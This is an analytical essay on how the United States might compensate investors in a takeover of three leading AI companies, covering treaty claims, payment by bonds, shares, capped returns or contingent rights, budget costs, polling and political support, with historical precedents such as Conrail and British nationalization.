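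If the body itself owed the money, investors would face a greater risk of not being paid. The International Tin Council, a group of 22 countries and the European Economic Community, bought tin to support its price until it ran out of money in October 1985, owing banks and metal traders hundreds of millions of pounds. In 1989 Britain's highest court held that the member states did not have to pay these debts because the Council was a separate legal person. The creditors settled the next year for £182.5 million.

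An international body may also be immune from lawsuits. In 2019 the US Supreme Court held that such bodies generally have no more immunity in American courts than foreign governments do, so people can sue them over some commercial activities. But a body's founding treaty can grant wider immunity. The European Court of Human Rights has accepted such immunity, but it considers it important whether people have another reasonable way to bring a claim.

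The three governments could avoid most of these problems by creating a claims tribunal and funding it in advance. The United States and Iran did this in 1981 to settle disputes left by Iran's revolution. Iranian assets supplied a $1 billion account, which Iran had to refill whenever it fell below $500 million. American claimants received more than $2 billion. A $1 billion account would be far too small for A, B and C. The Supreme Court let the president move the American claimants' lawsuits from American courts to the tribunal, but left open whether they could seek compensation for any loss the move caused.

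### Choosing the most generous forum

Investors who can bring claims in several forums have a reason to look for the best one. The American investor Ronald Lauder claimed that Czech regulators had destroyed his investment in a television station. He brought one case himself under an American treaty, and a Dutch company he controlled brought another under a Dutch treaty. In September 2001, one tribunal awarded Lauder nothing. Ten days later, the other ruled for his company, which later received about $270 million plus interest.

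An investor without a useful treaty can also move its shares to a company in a country that has one. MGX might transfer its Anthropic stake to a Singaporean subsidiary, for example, though the United States could deny that subsidiary protection if it had no substantial business in Singapore. Timing also matters. Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company after Australia announced plain packaging for cigarettes, and in 2015 arbitrators refused to hear the resulting claim because the company had reorganized in order to sue. But in a case against Venezuela, a tribunal accepted a reorganization that ExxonMobil had carried out before its dispute over nationalization began.

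AI investors who want this protection therefore need to act before a takeover becomes likely. Owners can also move the business abroad. In 1981, as France prepared to nationalize the bank Paribas, a group of friendly foreign investors took control of its Swiss subsidiary, putting it beyond the reach of French law. An AI company could similarly move contracts or copies of its models abroad, although export controls might stop it.

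Governments planning a joint takeover could limit this competition among forums by offering every shareholder the same market price and requiring anyone who accepts it to give up other claims. They could also require each tribunal to deduct money an investor had already received elsewhere. But they could not cancel Singapore's treaty rights without Singapore's consent, so they might have to invite it to join the agreement.

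## Forms of payment and how to finance them

Once the government knows how much it owes the owners of A, B and C, it has to choose how to pay them. The form of payment determines who loses if the valuation proves wrong. The government could use cash, bonds or shares in the merged entity. It could also promise the owners part of the future profits up to a cap, or an extra sum if the companies develop advanced AI.

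### Whether payment must be in cash

The Takings Clause does not mention cash. In the 1974 Conrail case, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that none of its decisions had held other forms of compensation inadequate. The Court called it "extremely questionable" whether the government would have to pay the whole value of seized property in cash. It did not settle the point because it treated the law as a bankruptcy reorganization, whereas A and B are not bankrupt.

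The special court that valued the railroads also dealt with some solvent companies, most of which had leased their tracks to the bankrupt ones. *In re the Valuation Proceedings under Sections 303(c) & 306* (Friendly, 1977) held that the government could pay these companies too in Conrail securities and certificates of value, which were federal promises to cover a shortfall. Some older cases had insisted on cash, but many of them concerned payment in land or state constitutions that required money. Friendly required compensation to be "sure and certain and equivalent in value" to the property. The certificates easily met this test because they paid 8 percent interest and were backed by the full credit of the United States.

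Most of the solvent companies could not have run trains on their own, so a court might distinguish them from a successful AI company. But Friendly's test does not depend on bankruptcy. A payment that A's investors could sell immediately for the full amount owed would probably satisfy it.

### Cash, deposits and judgments

Cash is the legally safest form of payment. But because taxpayers then own the companies, they bear all the risk of later changes in the companies' value.

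The Constitution bars the Treasury from spending money that Congress has not appropriated, so a takeover law should appropriate the $3 trillion. If the law did not, the owners could sue under the Tucker Act and collect from the Judgment Fund, a standing appropriation for court awards against the government. The U.S. Supreme Court pointed to this fund in a 1990 case about land under disused railroad tracks. The fund has never paid anything close to $3 trillion, and Congress could change its rules.

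The U.S. Code's *Public Buildings, Property, and Works* makes the government the owner of land as soon as it has filed a declaration of taking and deposited its estimate of the compensation. An appeal does not delay the transfer. The former owners can ask the court to pay them from the deposit while the valuation continues, and if the final award is higher, the court orders the government to pay the difference. Before using this procedure, the head of the agency must believe that the award will probably stay within any limit Congress has set, because the procedure commits the government to paying whatever the court decides.

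Suppose Congress adopts a similar procedure for shares. The government deposits $1.2 trillion for A, and three years later the court awards $1.5 trillion. The government then owes the remaining $0.3 trillion plus three years' interest on it, which is about $37 billion at 4 percent a year. Without a deposit, it would owe interest on the whole award, about $187 billion.

Interest for late payment is part of the compensation. In *Seaboard Air Line Railway Company v. United States* (1923), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the owner was entitled to enough to make late payment equivalent to payment on the day of the taking. The federal statute on land takings sets interest at the yield on one-year Treasury debt, which is much less than AI investors hope to earn. A low rate is still defensible because they would no longer carry the risk of owning the company.

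Officials also have a reason to deposit too little. The Supreme Court held in *Miller* that owners must repay any part of a deposit that exceeds the final award, but recovering money from millions of former shareholders would be nearly impossible. In 1884, by contrast, Congress let a railway company enter Cherokee land only after it had paid double the referees' award into court, which the Supreme Court accepted as sufficient security for the owners. Congress could protect A's investors in a similar way by placing extra Treasury bonds with the court until the case ended.

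### Government bonds

The government would almost certainly borrow the $3 trillion, since that is more than half of a year's federal revenue. It could sell bonds to the public and give the owners cash, or give the bonds directly to the owners. Both methods add the same amount to the national debt. Giving the owners bonds avoids having to find buyers for $3 trillion of bonds at once, but many owners would soon try to sell theirs.

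At 4.5 percent, the interest would be $135 billion a year. The federal government already spends about $1 trillion a year on net interest, so its bill would rise by roughly 13 percent. If the extra borrowing also raised interest rates by a tenth of a percentage point, the existing debt would eventually cost about $30 billion more a year.

The companies' current profits would cover little of this interest. A's half is $67.5 billion a year, whereas Anthropic's adjusted profit in the third quarter of 2026 was about $10 billion at an annual rate. The state would start with $3 trillion in assets and $3 trillion in debt. If all three companies had A's mix of possible futures and all disappointed, the assets would be worth $0.4 trillion and the debt would be unchanged.

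A court would probably accept Treasury bonds as payment if their market value equaled the compensation owed. A bond's face value can overstate its market value. When new bonds pay 4.5 percent, a 30-year bond that pays 3 percent is worth only about $76 per $100 of face value. Owners who were owed $3 trillion and received that face value in 3 percent bonds would be about $0.73 trillion short, and they could claim the difference.

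### Britain's compensation bonds

Britain paid for its railways mostly in bonds after the Second World War. The transport minister told Parliament that compensation would be based on average share prices over six days in November 1946, or on prices in the months before Labour's 1945 election victory if those were higher (Hansard, *HC Deb 18 November 1946 vol 430 cc518-22*, 1946). One member complained that Bank of England shareholders had kept their old income when the state took over the Bank, but railway shareholders would not. A safe bond normally pays less than a risky share of the same value, so a fall in income does not prove that the compensation was too low.

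On January 1, 1948, railway investors received British Transport stock, a government-backed bond. It paid 3 percent interest and had to be repaid by July 1988, according to a Treasury minute in Hansard's *HC Deb 10 February 1948 vol 447 cc32-4W* (1948). The Treasury judged that this rate would make the bond worth its face value on the day it was issued. Investors who sold promptly at face value received their full compensation.

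Investors who kept the bonds lost heavily. By March 1968, £100 of the bonds was worth only £30 11s in 1948 money, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 19 March 1968 vol 761 c64W* (1968). *Inflation* (Allen, 2003) gives a price index that roughly doubled over those 20 years, which implies that the bonds were selling for about £64, because interest rates had risen and buyers would no longer pay full price for a 3 percent bond. By 1988, £100 bought what about £7.40 had bought in 1948. An investor who held £100 of the bonds to the end would have received only about £60 in 1948 purchasing power, even including 40 years of interest before tax.

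Coal owners waited longer for their bonds. The state took over the mines in January 1947 but issued the bonds between June 1950 and December 1956, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 01 June 1962 vol 660 cc163-4W* (1962). It had to issue bonds with a face value of £262 million to settle £242 million of compensation, because their market price was by then often below face value. It also paid the owners about £64 million for the delay.

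Although the bonds gave investors a poor return, *‘A very poor bag of physical assets’* (1996), a history of the British railway settlement, concludes that the 1947 terms overestimated the industry's value. An American court would judge bonds by their market value when A's investors received them, so those investors would have no claim if inflation later rose. They could protect themselves by selling the bonds, if the law did not restrict resale. Congress could also pay with inflation-linked bonds, which the Treasury already issues. Their principal rises with consumer prices, so taxpayers would bear the inflation risk.

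### Shares in the merged entity

Paying the former owners in shares of the merged entity requires no borrowing at first, and it leaves them with the risk that the entity will fail. A court would probably accept shares only if the owners could also claim cash for any shortfall in value on the day of the exchange. The shares would be hard to value that day if they had no market price, and harder still if the state controlled the entity and had not said whether the entity would pay dividends.

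The government could also guarantee a minimum price. When the Penn Central railroad absorbed the bankrupt New Haven line in 1968, it paid partly in its own shares, valued at $87.50 each. The market price later fell below that. A court therefore ordered Penn Central to pay the difference in cash, with payment due in 1978 unless the price reached $87.50 for five days before then. The U.S. Supreme Court approved this formula in June 1970, about a week after Penn Central itself filed for bankruptcy.

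A guarantee from the merged entity would be just as unreliable, because the entity would be least able to honor it when the owners needed it. A Treasury guarantee would be much stronger, but it would return most of the risk to taxpayers and leave any gains with the owners. The five-day rule is also risky for the owners if the state runs the company, since officials could end the guarantee by releasing good news that raised the price for a week.

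### Capped returns

A capped return lets investors share in profits until they have received a fixed amount. When OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company.

OpenAI removed the caps in October 2025, when it turned the business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. It argued that a cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate advanced AI but made less sense with many strong competitors. It also needed money. SoftBank had agreed in March to invest up to $40 billion, but that could have fallen to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. The nonprofit gave up its claim to profits above the caps and received the stake and the right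 to further shares described earlier.

OpenAI's early investors had agreed to their caps, but if the government imposed a cap on A's existing investors, it would be taking any value above the cap. Suppose the government took over A but let them keep its profits up to a present value of $3 trillion. The advanced-AI scenario would contribute $0.3 trillion to the value of their claim, ordinary success $0.5 trillion and disappointment $0.1 trillion, for a total of $0.9 trillion. A court that valued A at $1.5 trillion would therefore probably order the government to pay another $0.6 trillion in cash.

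This arrangement leaves investors with the losses if A disappoints and gives the public the largest gains if A succeeds. State managers could keep payments to investors low by cutting A's prices or spending all its revenue on research. The public could also lose the benefit of the cap if A later needed private money, because new investors might demand that the cap be removed, as OpenAI's investors did.

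### Paying for advanced AI only if it arrives

A contingent payment right could separate the dispute about advanced AI from the rest of the price. The government would pay A's investors $0.6 trillion now for the two ordinary scenarios and give them a right that pays only in the advanced-AI scenario. If the right has a 10 percent chance of paying $9 trillion in present value, it is worth $0.9 trillion today and the total is $1.5 trillion. If the government caps the right at $3 trillion, it is worth $0.3 trillion and the total falls to $0.9 trillion.

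The table shows what A's investors would receive in each case, in trillions of dollars at present value.

| What happens to A | Investors keep their shares | $1.5 trillion in cash | $0.6 trillion and uncapped right | $0.6 trillion and capped right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced AI (10%) | 9.0 | 1.5 | 9.6 | 3.6 |
| Ordinary success (40%) | 1.25 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Disappointment (50%) | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
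| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

To make the capped version worth the full $1.5 trillion, the government would have to pay $1.2 trillion at the start.

The uncapped right makes the disputed probability matter much less. If one expert puts the chance of advanced AI at 5 percent and another at 15 percent, their valuations of A differ by about $830 billion, but their figures for the initial payment differ by only about $67 billion because that payment covers only the ordinary scenarios. Both sides would still have to agree on the $9 trillion.

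If advanced AI arrived in ten years, compensation with a present value of $9 trillion would by then have grown to about $28 trillion at a 12 percent discount rate, close to a year of American economic output today. The government could afford this only by paying in installments from A's profits, and the law should specify this. If those profits never materialized, taxpayers would have to cover the payments or the government would have to break its promise to investors.

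A right with a 90 percent chance of paying nothing is hardly "sure and certain". Conrail's shares were uncertain too, but the government had promised to make up any shortfall. In *Horne*, the raisin case, the U.S. Supreme Court (2015) noted that the value of the growers' claim on later proceeds depended on the government's discretion, and that the claim was worth nothing in one of the two years. Such a claim counts as part of the compensation at most. A court would therefore probably value the right on the day A's investors received it and order the government to pay any shortfall in cash.

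It would be safest to let each investor choose between the full price in cash or bonds and the smaller payment with the right. Investors who chose the right could hardly claim later that the government had forced it on them. They would tend to be the ones most confident about advanced AI, so the government would still owe most of the additional payments if advanced AI arrived, while also paying the doubters in full. If investors could trade the right, its price would also help a court value it.

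### Defining the trigger

Private buyers have used contingent payment rights mostly when buying drug companies. When Bristol Myers Squibb bought Celgene in 2019, it promised Celgene's shareholders an extra $9 a share if regulators approved three drugs by set dates. Regulators approved one of the drugs 36 days late, so the holders lost about $6.4 billion. The holders' trustee sued, accusing the company of deliberate delay, which it denied.

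The trigger for A would be much harder to define than a drug approval. A capability test could require A's systems to match skilled people at most kinds of paid work, but experts would disagree about the tasks and standards, and the state could keep its best model out of the test. A profit test is easier to audit. The right might, for example, start to pay when A's annual profit, adjusted for inflation, exceeded $500 billion. A sliding scale would be better than a single threshold, because an all-or-nothing payment would give officials a reason to keep profits just below the threshold.

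A state owner could keep profits low by giving A's services to the army for free, selling them cheaply to the public, or moving the most profitable models to another agency. Some of these policies might be good for the country, which makes it harder to prove that officials chose them to avoid paying investors. The law could count government use at market prices, include profits from any successor that used A's models or staff, and let independent auditors inspect the accounts. It could also require payment if the state sold A at a high price before the trigger.

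If the state closed A for safety reasons under a rule that also stopped private companies, A's investors would probably have lost their future profits even without a takeover, so paying them in full would be too generous. But if the state continued the same research elsewhere, the right should cover that research.

### Nuclear patents and secrecy

Congress faced a similar problem in 1946 with inventions that only the government could use. The Atomic Energy Act of that year barred new patents on inventions useful solely for making nuclear material or weapons and let the new Atomic Energy Commission take existing ones. Owners of seized patents could no longer sell or license them and could only claim compensation, as Turchetti explains in a study of patents on radioactive materials. A Patent Compensation Board considered the claims.

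One of the best-known awards was for a method of producing radioactive substances with slow neutrons, which Enrico Fermi and his colleagues discovered in Rome in the 1930s. They received an American patent in 1940, and the method became essential to the wartime bomb project. Turchetti's *Slow Neutrons* describes how secrecy laws kept Fermi and Emilio Segrè from telling their fellow inventors why the patent had become so valuable. In October 1945 a senior official agreed to about $900,000, but negotiations stalled, and the 1946 law then passed the matter to the new commission. In 1953 the inventors received $300,000 for the use of the method and the partial loss of their rights, according to Physics Today's *Patent Claim Settled* (1953).

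The government's patent attorney told Congress that an inventor who refused its offer could sue but would have no way to get the facts needed to prove the claim. Holders of a contingent payment right in A would be in the same position if the state classified A's capabilities and accounts. Britain promised two physicists in its wartime program 14 percent of the profits from their fission patents, and such a promise is also hard to enforce if the profits are secret.

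Congress could reduce this risk by appointing judges and auditors with access to classified information and requiring them to decide every year whether the trigger had occurred. If officials withheld records from them, the law could presume that it had occurred.

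## How the cost affects political support

Congress would have to approve the cost of about $3 trillion, no matter how the government paid for companies A, B and C. Some lawmakers would object to the price, and others would object to public ownership even if it were free. A higher price would make the companies' owners more likely to accept a takeover.

### $3 trillion in the federal budget

The table compares the purchase with rounded figures for the federal government's yearly budget and debt, and with the bank rescue of 2008.

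| | Approximate amount | $3 trillion in comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federal spending in a year | $7 trillion | About 40 percent |
| Federal revenue in a year | Just over $5 trillion | More than half |
| Federal deficit in a year | Just under $2 trillion | More than one and a half times as much |
| Federal debt owed to the public | More than $30 trillion | About a tenth |
| Bank rescue that Congress authorized in 2008 | $0.7 trillion | More than four times as much |

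The purchase would cost about $8,800 per person in the country and would require Congress to raise the federal debt limit. Congress set the limit at $41.1 trillion in July 2025, and the debt it covers had passed $39 trillion by mid-2026.

The 2008 financial rescue shows how unpopular such spending can be. The House of Representatives rejected the first version on September 29, and stock prices plunged. It passed a revised version four days later. The Treasury eventually spent about $440 billion and recovered all but about $31 billion, but many voters stayed angry. Senator Robert Bennett of Utah lost his party's nomination in 2010 partly because he had voted for the rescue.

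The official cost of a takeover would depend on the accounting method. The federal government normally records a purchase of shares as spending, which would add the full $3 trillion to that year's deficit. For the 2008 rescue, Congress told officials to count only the expected loss, adjusted for risk. Under that method, the recorded cost of buying A, B and C at market value would be almost nothing, and a 30 percent control premium would add $0.9 trillion. Supporters and opponents could therefore quote very different figures for the same purchase.

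Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. A budget procedure called reconciliation requires only a simple majority, but it excludes provisions that have little to do with the budget. Congress might pass the payment this way and still lack the votes for rules on who would run the companies. The president could veto either bill.

### Cheaper forms of control

A high price might block a takeover or push the government toward cheaper measures. Officials could start by monitoring the companies, then require licenses for new models, demand seats on the boards, and take small stakes. They would buy a whole company only if these measures failed.

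President Trump's position fits this pattern. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that he told TIME magazine he would not nationalize the leading AI companies but "might" take stakes in them. But he talked about profit rather than the cost of a full takeover, saying the government had made about $60 billion on its stake in Intel. He also opposed AI regulation, which is usually the cheapest substitute for ownership.

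Some opponents would object at any price. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) rejects small stakes as well as full ownership, even though a stake that a company gives away costs taxpayers nothing. The institute, which favors free markets, argues that officials would start choosing which companies and technologies succeed. It prefers broad taxes and general regulations.

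Cost also matters less in an emergency. In March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread, the Senate approved about $2 trillion of aid by a vote of 96 to 0. If an AI system had just caused a disaster, Congress might likewise accept paying $3 trillion in compensation. The price is a much bigger obstacle when the danger is still a forecast, which is when safety advocates would most like the government to act.

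### Supporters and opponents in 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to have both money and control. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argued that voting shares and board seats would give the public a direct role in deciding the future of AI.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Sanders that he also wanted the public to own part of the AI companies but could not support a 50 percent stake (Fortune, 2026). He reportedly proposed instead that each leading company give up 5 percent (Moon, 2026). A small voluntary gift like this could be a cheap way to weaken support for a large compulsory transfer. Anthropic had not discussed a government stake with the White House by early July, according to PYMNTS (2026).

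Trump's officials disagreed about what to do with any shares. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favored a national wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to use the shares to fund Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children.

Republicans outside the government disagreed too. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described months of attacks on AI companies by Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser with a large conservative audience. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion". Alex Karp, the chief executive of the defense software company Palantir, opposed nationalization but thought its supporters had the momentum, which he blamed on executives who boast that AI lets them fire most of their staff.

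Critics of public stakes include people hostile to the AI companies. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) asked how the government would protect the public from losses if AI share prices fell. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier argued that a government that profits from AI shares will want to remove regulations and suppress competition. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) similarly argued that even a small holding would give the government a reason to help a company grow, since a 2 percent stake in a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion.

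The Sanders fund would give voters a financial stake in this conflict, because it could pay each person about $1,000 a year from assets of about $7 trillion. If a new safety rule lowered AI share prices by 20 percent, the fund would lose $1.4 trillion and the yearly payment would fall by about $200. Politicians might hesitate to pass such a rule even if they thought it necessary.

### What the polls measured

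Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked respondents whether they supported the Sanders plan, which would make AI companies transfer 50 percent of their stock to a public fund. Support was 69 percent among the half who were told the proposal came from "a Senator" and 64 percent among the half who saw Sanders's name.

His name made a larger difference among Republicans. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) put their support at 59 percent without it and 48 percent with it. Without his name, support was 82 percent among Democrats and 77 percent among independents. A Republican sponsor might therefore win more votes for the same bill.

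Most of this support was mild. When the question omitted Sanders's name, 48 percent of respondents somewhat supported the plan and only 21 percent strongly supported it. Opponents would have many mild supporters to try to persuade once companies began advertising against the bill.

Other polls asked about related subjects.

| Poll | What it measured | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) | Greater threat to the country | More voters chose Big Tech than big government |
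| Verasight, June | Who should have the final say in AI safety disputes | 49 percent chose the government, 15 percent the companies |
| ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) | Using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply | 35 percent supported it, 45 percent opposed it |

The last result comes from February, when the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop limits on the military use of its models. Respondents in the two June polls were more sympathetic to the government, but the polls' questions differ too much to prove that opinion changed. Many people may also want the government to stop a dangerous product without wanting it to force a company to help the military.

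Democratic voters seem the most open to full public ownership. *Popularist Public Ownership* (People's Policy Project, 2026) describes a poll in which more Democrats supported than opposed public ownership and operation of AI. The project campaigns for public ownership and a contributor commissioned the poll, so an independent survey would be stronger evidence.

Verasight's question did not mention paying the owners. Respondents may have pictured a transfer that would cost them nothing, so the 69 percent figure is weak evidence about support for a $3 trillion purchase. A useful poll would tell one group the price per person and another group that the owners would get nothing.

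### Small shareholders and pension funds

Now that Anthropic and SpaceX have sold shares to the public, a takeover could affect many people who never chose to invest in AI. Pension funds buy shares in large listed companies for their members, and index funds, which hold every company on a published list, do the same for millions of savers.

These savers could lose a noticeable amount under the Sanders bill. The American stock market is worth roughly $70 trillion, so a $7 trillion transfer would take about a tenth of it, or about $10,000 from someone with $100,000 in a broad index fund. This is a rough figure, because some of the $7 trillion would come from unlisted companies such as OpenAI.

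Many small investors might still gain overall. A payment of $1,000 a year forever is worth $20,000 today at a discount rate of 5 percent. On these figures, anyone with less than about $200,000 in stock would gain more from the payments than they lost on their shares, provided the fund could afford the payments. Most American families own far less stock than that, and the richest tenth of households own roughly nine-tenths of all household-owned stock.

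Pension funds would have good reason to oppose an uncompensated takeover, because they would still owe their members the same pensions. If the government paid the full market price, the funds would lose only the chance of later gains. Public listings therefore make an uncompensated takeover harder to pass, but should do less to stop a compensated one. But small shareholders do not always have enough influence to win payment. Northern Rock, the failed British mortgage bank, had more than 100,000 small shareholders, and they received nothing.

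The payments to founders would also be very visible. If A's seven founders held as many shares as Anthropic's, they would receive a total of about $140 billion at the offering price. Opponents could describe the takeover as a gift to billionaires, even if much of the $3 trillion went to other investors.

After its 1974 revolution, Portugal dealt with a similar complaint by giving small owners bonds with higher interest and earlier repayment than the bonds it gave large owners. The Takings Clause would prevent Congress from paying large owners less than market value, but Congress could pay small owners sooner or give them extra. The government would also recover some of the money through taxes. Founders who had paid almost nothing for their shares would owe about 24 percent in federal tax, or roughly $33 billion on $140 billion. Some might postpone the tax, because the law lets owners do so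 if they replace seized property with similar property.

### Whether payment wins consent

Britain's abolition of slavery in most of its colonies is an extreme example of paying owners to stop resisting. Slave owners and their allies had many seats in Parliament. The government first offered slave owners a loan of £15 million, then a grant of £20 million after they objected. Parliament approved the grant in 1833. It equaled about 40 percent of the government's annual spending. The same share of the U.S. government's annual spending today would be about $3 trillion.

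Britain's payment to slave owners covered less than half of the officially assessed value of the enslaved people. The law made up part of the difference by forcing most of them to keep working for their former owners as unpaid "apprentices", until protests and public pressure ended that system in 1838. The roughly 800,000 people freed received no compensation. The government borrowed most of the money, and taxpayers finished repaying the debt only in 2015.

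Compensation for abolishing slavery went to slave owners, who could block the law, and none went to the people they had enslaved. A government takeover of AI companies could repeat that pattern if it paid investors in full and did nothing for workers who had lost their jobs to AI. Owning shares is morally nothing like owning people, and the wrong would be much smaller.

Germany spread its payments more widely when it decided in 2020 to stop burning coal for electricity by 2038. It promised €4.35 billion to RWE and LEAG, the main producers of brown coal, and they gave up their right to sue. It also planned up to €40 billion of aid for coal-mining regions, about nine times as much. Critics argued that the companies received too much because many of the plants would soon have lost money anyway. In 2022 RWE agreed to close its plants by 2030, eight years early, without asking for more compensation.

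When Germany decided in 2011 to close its nuclear plants early, the government offered the owners no payment for the shorter deadlines, and they sued. The country's highest court ruled in 2016 that some of them deserved compensation, and the government settled for about €2.4 billion in 2021. Refusing to pay at first saved the government nothing on those claims and led to a decade of disputes.

Paying investors can also reduce public support for a government. Before Britain's 2019 election, the Labour Party promised to nationalize water companies, energy networks, the postal service and railways, and later added part of the telephone company BT. Before Labour announced the BT plan, the Confederation of British Industry, a business group, estimated that the nationalizations would initially cost £196 billion. Labour replied that the government would exchange bonds for shares and would own businesses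 worth the money. It also said that Parliament would set the price and might deduct items such as pension deficits, which alarmed investors. National Grid and SSE, two energy companies, moved ownership of British businesses to foreign subsidiaries that investment treaties might protect.

Labour won only 202 seats in the 2019 election, its fewest since 1935, and the shares of several energy and water companies rose sharply the next morning. Brexit and the party's leader, Jeremy Corbyn, dominated the campaign, and polls had found majority support for public ownership of railways and water, so the cost of nationalization was probably not the main reason for the defeat. After returning to power in 2024, Labour used a cheaper method for passenger trains, taking over each private operator's contract as it ended. An AI company's shares have no end date, so the United States could not copy this approach.

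The British and German cases suggest that compensation works best for winning over a small number of organized owners who can delay or block the law. It does less to persuade voters, and a price that satisfies the owners may reduce voters' support.

### Buying after a crash

The government could wait until the companies were cheap, as Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders recommended in August 2026 in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They argue that the companies may never make lasting profits, because new models lose their value within months and competitors give similar ones away. Under their proposal, if investors abandoned OpenAI and Anthropic, the government would turn the companies' research teams into national laboratories and run their data centers like public utilities. Executives and investors would get no "golden parachute".

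Waiting would save a lot of money if the companies failed. The table assumes that B and C have the same mix of possible futures as A.

| What happens to all three companies | Probability | Combined value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced-AI scenario | 10% | $18 trillion |
| Ordinary success | 40% | $2.5 trillion |
| Disappointment | 50% | $0.4 trillion |
| Average | | $3 trillion |

A government that waited would have an even chance of paying $0.4 trillion instead of $3 trillion, but also a 10 percent chance of paying $18 trillion, about two and a half years of federal spending. On average, it would pay the same as if it bought now. Waiting makes sense for a government that would buy only after a failure, as Schneier and Sanders propose, but it is a poor strategy for one that fears advanced AI, because the companies would cost the most when it most needed to control them.

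Taking over a failed company could also be expensive. Anthropic and OpenAI have together promised to spend about $1.65 trillion, mostly on computing power. If the government bought their shares, the companies would still be bound by those promises. If it let the companies enter bankruptcy first, a court could allow them to cancel contracts, and suppliers might recover only part of what they are owed. The government used bankruptcy to rescue General Motors in 2009. It invested about $50 billion, took about 61 percent of the new company and left the old shareholders with nothing. It later lost about $11 billion.

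Schneier and Sanders would also match researchers' pay to civil service salaries. Most federal salaries are capped at around $200,000, a small fraction of what leading AI researchers earn. The government might therefore buy the companies cheaply and then lose the people it needed. After an industry-wide crash, however, those researchers would have fewer better-paid jobs to leave for.

### How threats affect the price

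Threats of a takeover could help cause a company to fail, which would make it cheaper to buy. In a scenario jhallard imagines, a public fight with the government makes investors nervous, which lowers the company's value and makes it harder to raise money. The company then struggles to pay for computing power it has already ordered. Because its collapse would also hurt its suppliers, the government guarantees its debts and demands board seats in return. Key staff leave meanwhile, so the government ends up controlling a weaker company.

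In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use emergency powers against Anthropic and then labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Senator Sanders introduced his bill between February and November. Anthropic's value still rose from $380 billion to $1.5 trillion over those months. Investors probably thought a takeover was unlikely, or expected enough growth to outweigh the risk. A bill with a majority in Congress could affect the company's value much more.

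Officials who lowered A's price through threats might not save money either. A court could add back to the compensation any part of the drop it attributed to the takeover plans, and any damage to A's research would be permanent.

jhallard also gives a reason to wait. If AI takes over more of the work of AI research, a company will depend less on staff who can quit, and the government could replace its executives with less disruption. But AI that could do this work would probably make the companies far more valuable. The government might then solve its staffing problem just as the price moved out of reach.

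### How expected payment changes investment

The compensation owners expect also affects how much they build before any takeover. In a 1984 article, the economists Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro showed that full payment can make owners build too much. Their example was land the government might later need, such as a valley it might flood. An owner who expects full payment will ignore the risk of flooding and put up buildings, even though the water would destroy them.

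Suppose A can spend x billion dollars on data centers that will then be worth 20√x billion. The probability of a takeover is q, and the government pays a fraction k of the value. A's expected profit is:

(1 − q + qk) × 20√x − x

A earns the most when another dollar of spending adds exactly one dollar of expected value, which happens at:

x = 100(1 − q + qk)²

With q at 0.3, A spends $100 billion if it expects full payment and $49 billion if it expects none. The best amount of spending for society depends on what happens to the data centers afterwards. The table shows the expected gain to society after subtracting A's spending.

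| Payment A expects | A's spending | Gain if a takeover makes the data centers worthless | Gain if they keep their value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full value | $100 billion | $40 billion | $100 billion |
| Half of value | $72 billion | $47 billion | $98 billion |
| Nothing | $49 billion | $49 billion | $91 billion |

If a takeover would make the data centers worthless, society does best when A expects no payment, because A then allows for the risk that its spending will be wasted. If the government would keep using the data centers, society does best when A expects full payment, because the spending is useful whoever owns them and A would build too few if it expected less.

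American law roughly follows this logic. It usually requires payment when the government seizes and runs a business, but not when a general ban leaves equipment idle. If the government planned to buy A and then shut down its most dangerous research, full payment would encourage A to spend too much on that research beforehand. A fixed payment would avoid this, since A could not increase it by building more. But the Takings Clause normally requires the market value on the day of the taking, which includes whatever A has added.

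The three economists also argued for compensation because officials who can take property for free may ignore what it is worth to its owners and take too much. Having to pay $3 trillion would force Congress to consider whether public ownership was worth the money. The political obstacle could therefore be useful, unless it stopped a takeover whose benefits exceeded its cost.

### The case for paying discouraged owners

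In 1967, the law professor Frank Michelman offered a broader test that compares the cost of arranging compensation with what he called demoralization costs. These include the distress of unpaid owners and their sympathizers, and the production lost when others fear the same treatment. Under his test, the government should pay if arranging compensation would cost less than demoralization. If both costs exceed the project's benefit, the government should drop it.

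Suppose that valuing A, B and C and settling every lawsuit would cost $60 billion, while an unpaid seizure would frighten biotechnology and robotics companies into abandoning $200 billion worth of useful research. The government should then pay. If the takeover would bring a benefit of only $50 billion, which is less than either cost, the government should not take the companies over at all. The $3 trillion of compensation does not count as a cost in this test, because it only moves money from taxpayers to owners. Raising that money through taxes or borrowing can still harm the economy, which makes paying less attractive than the test suggests.

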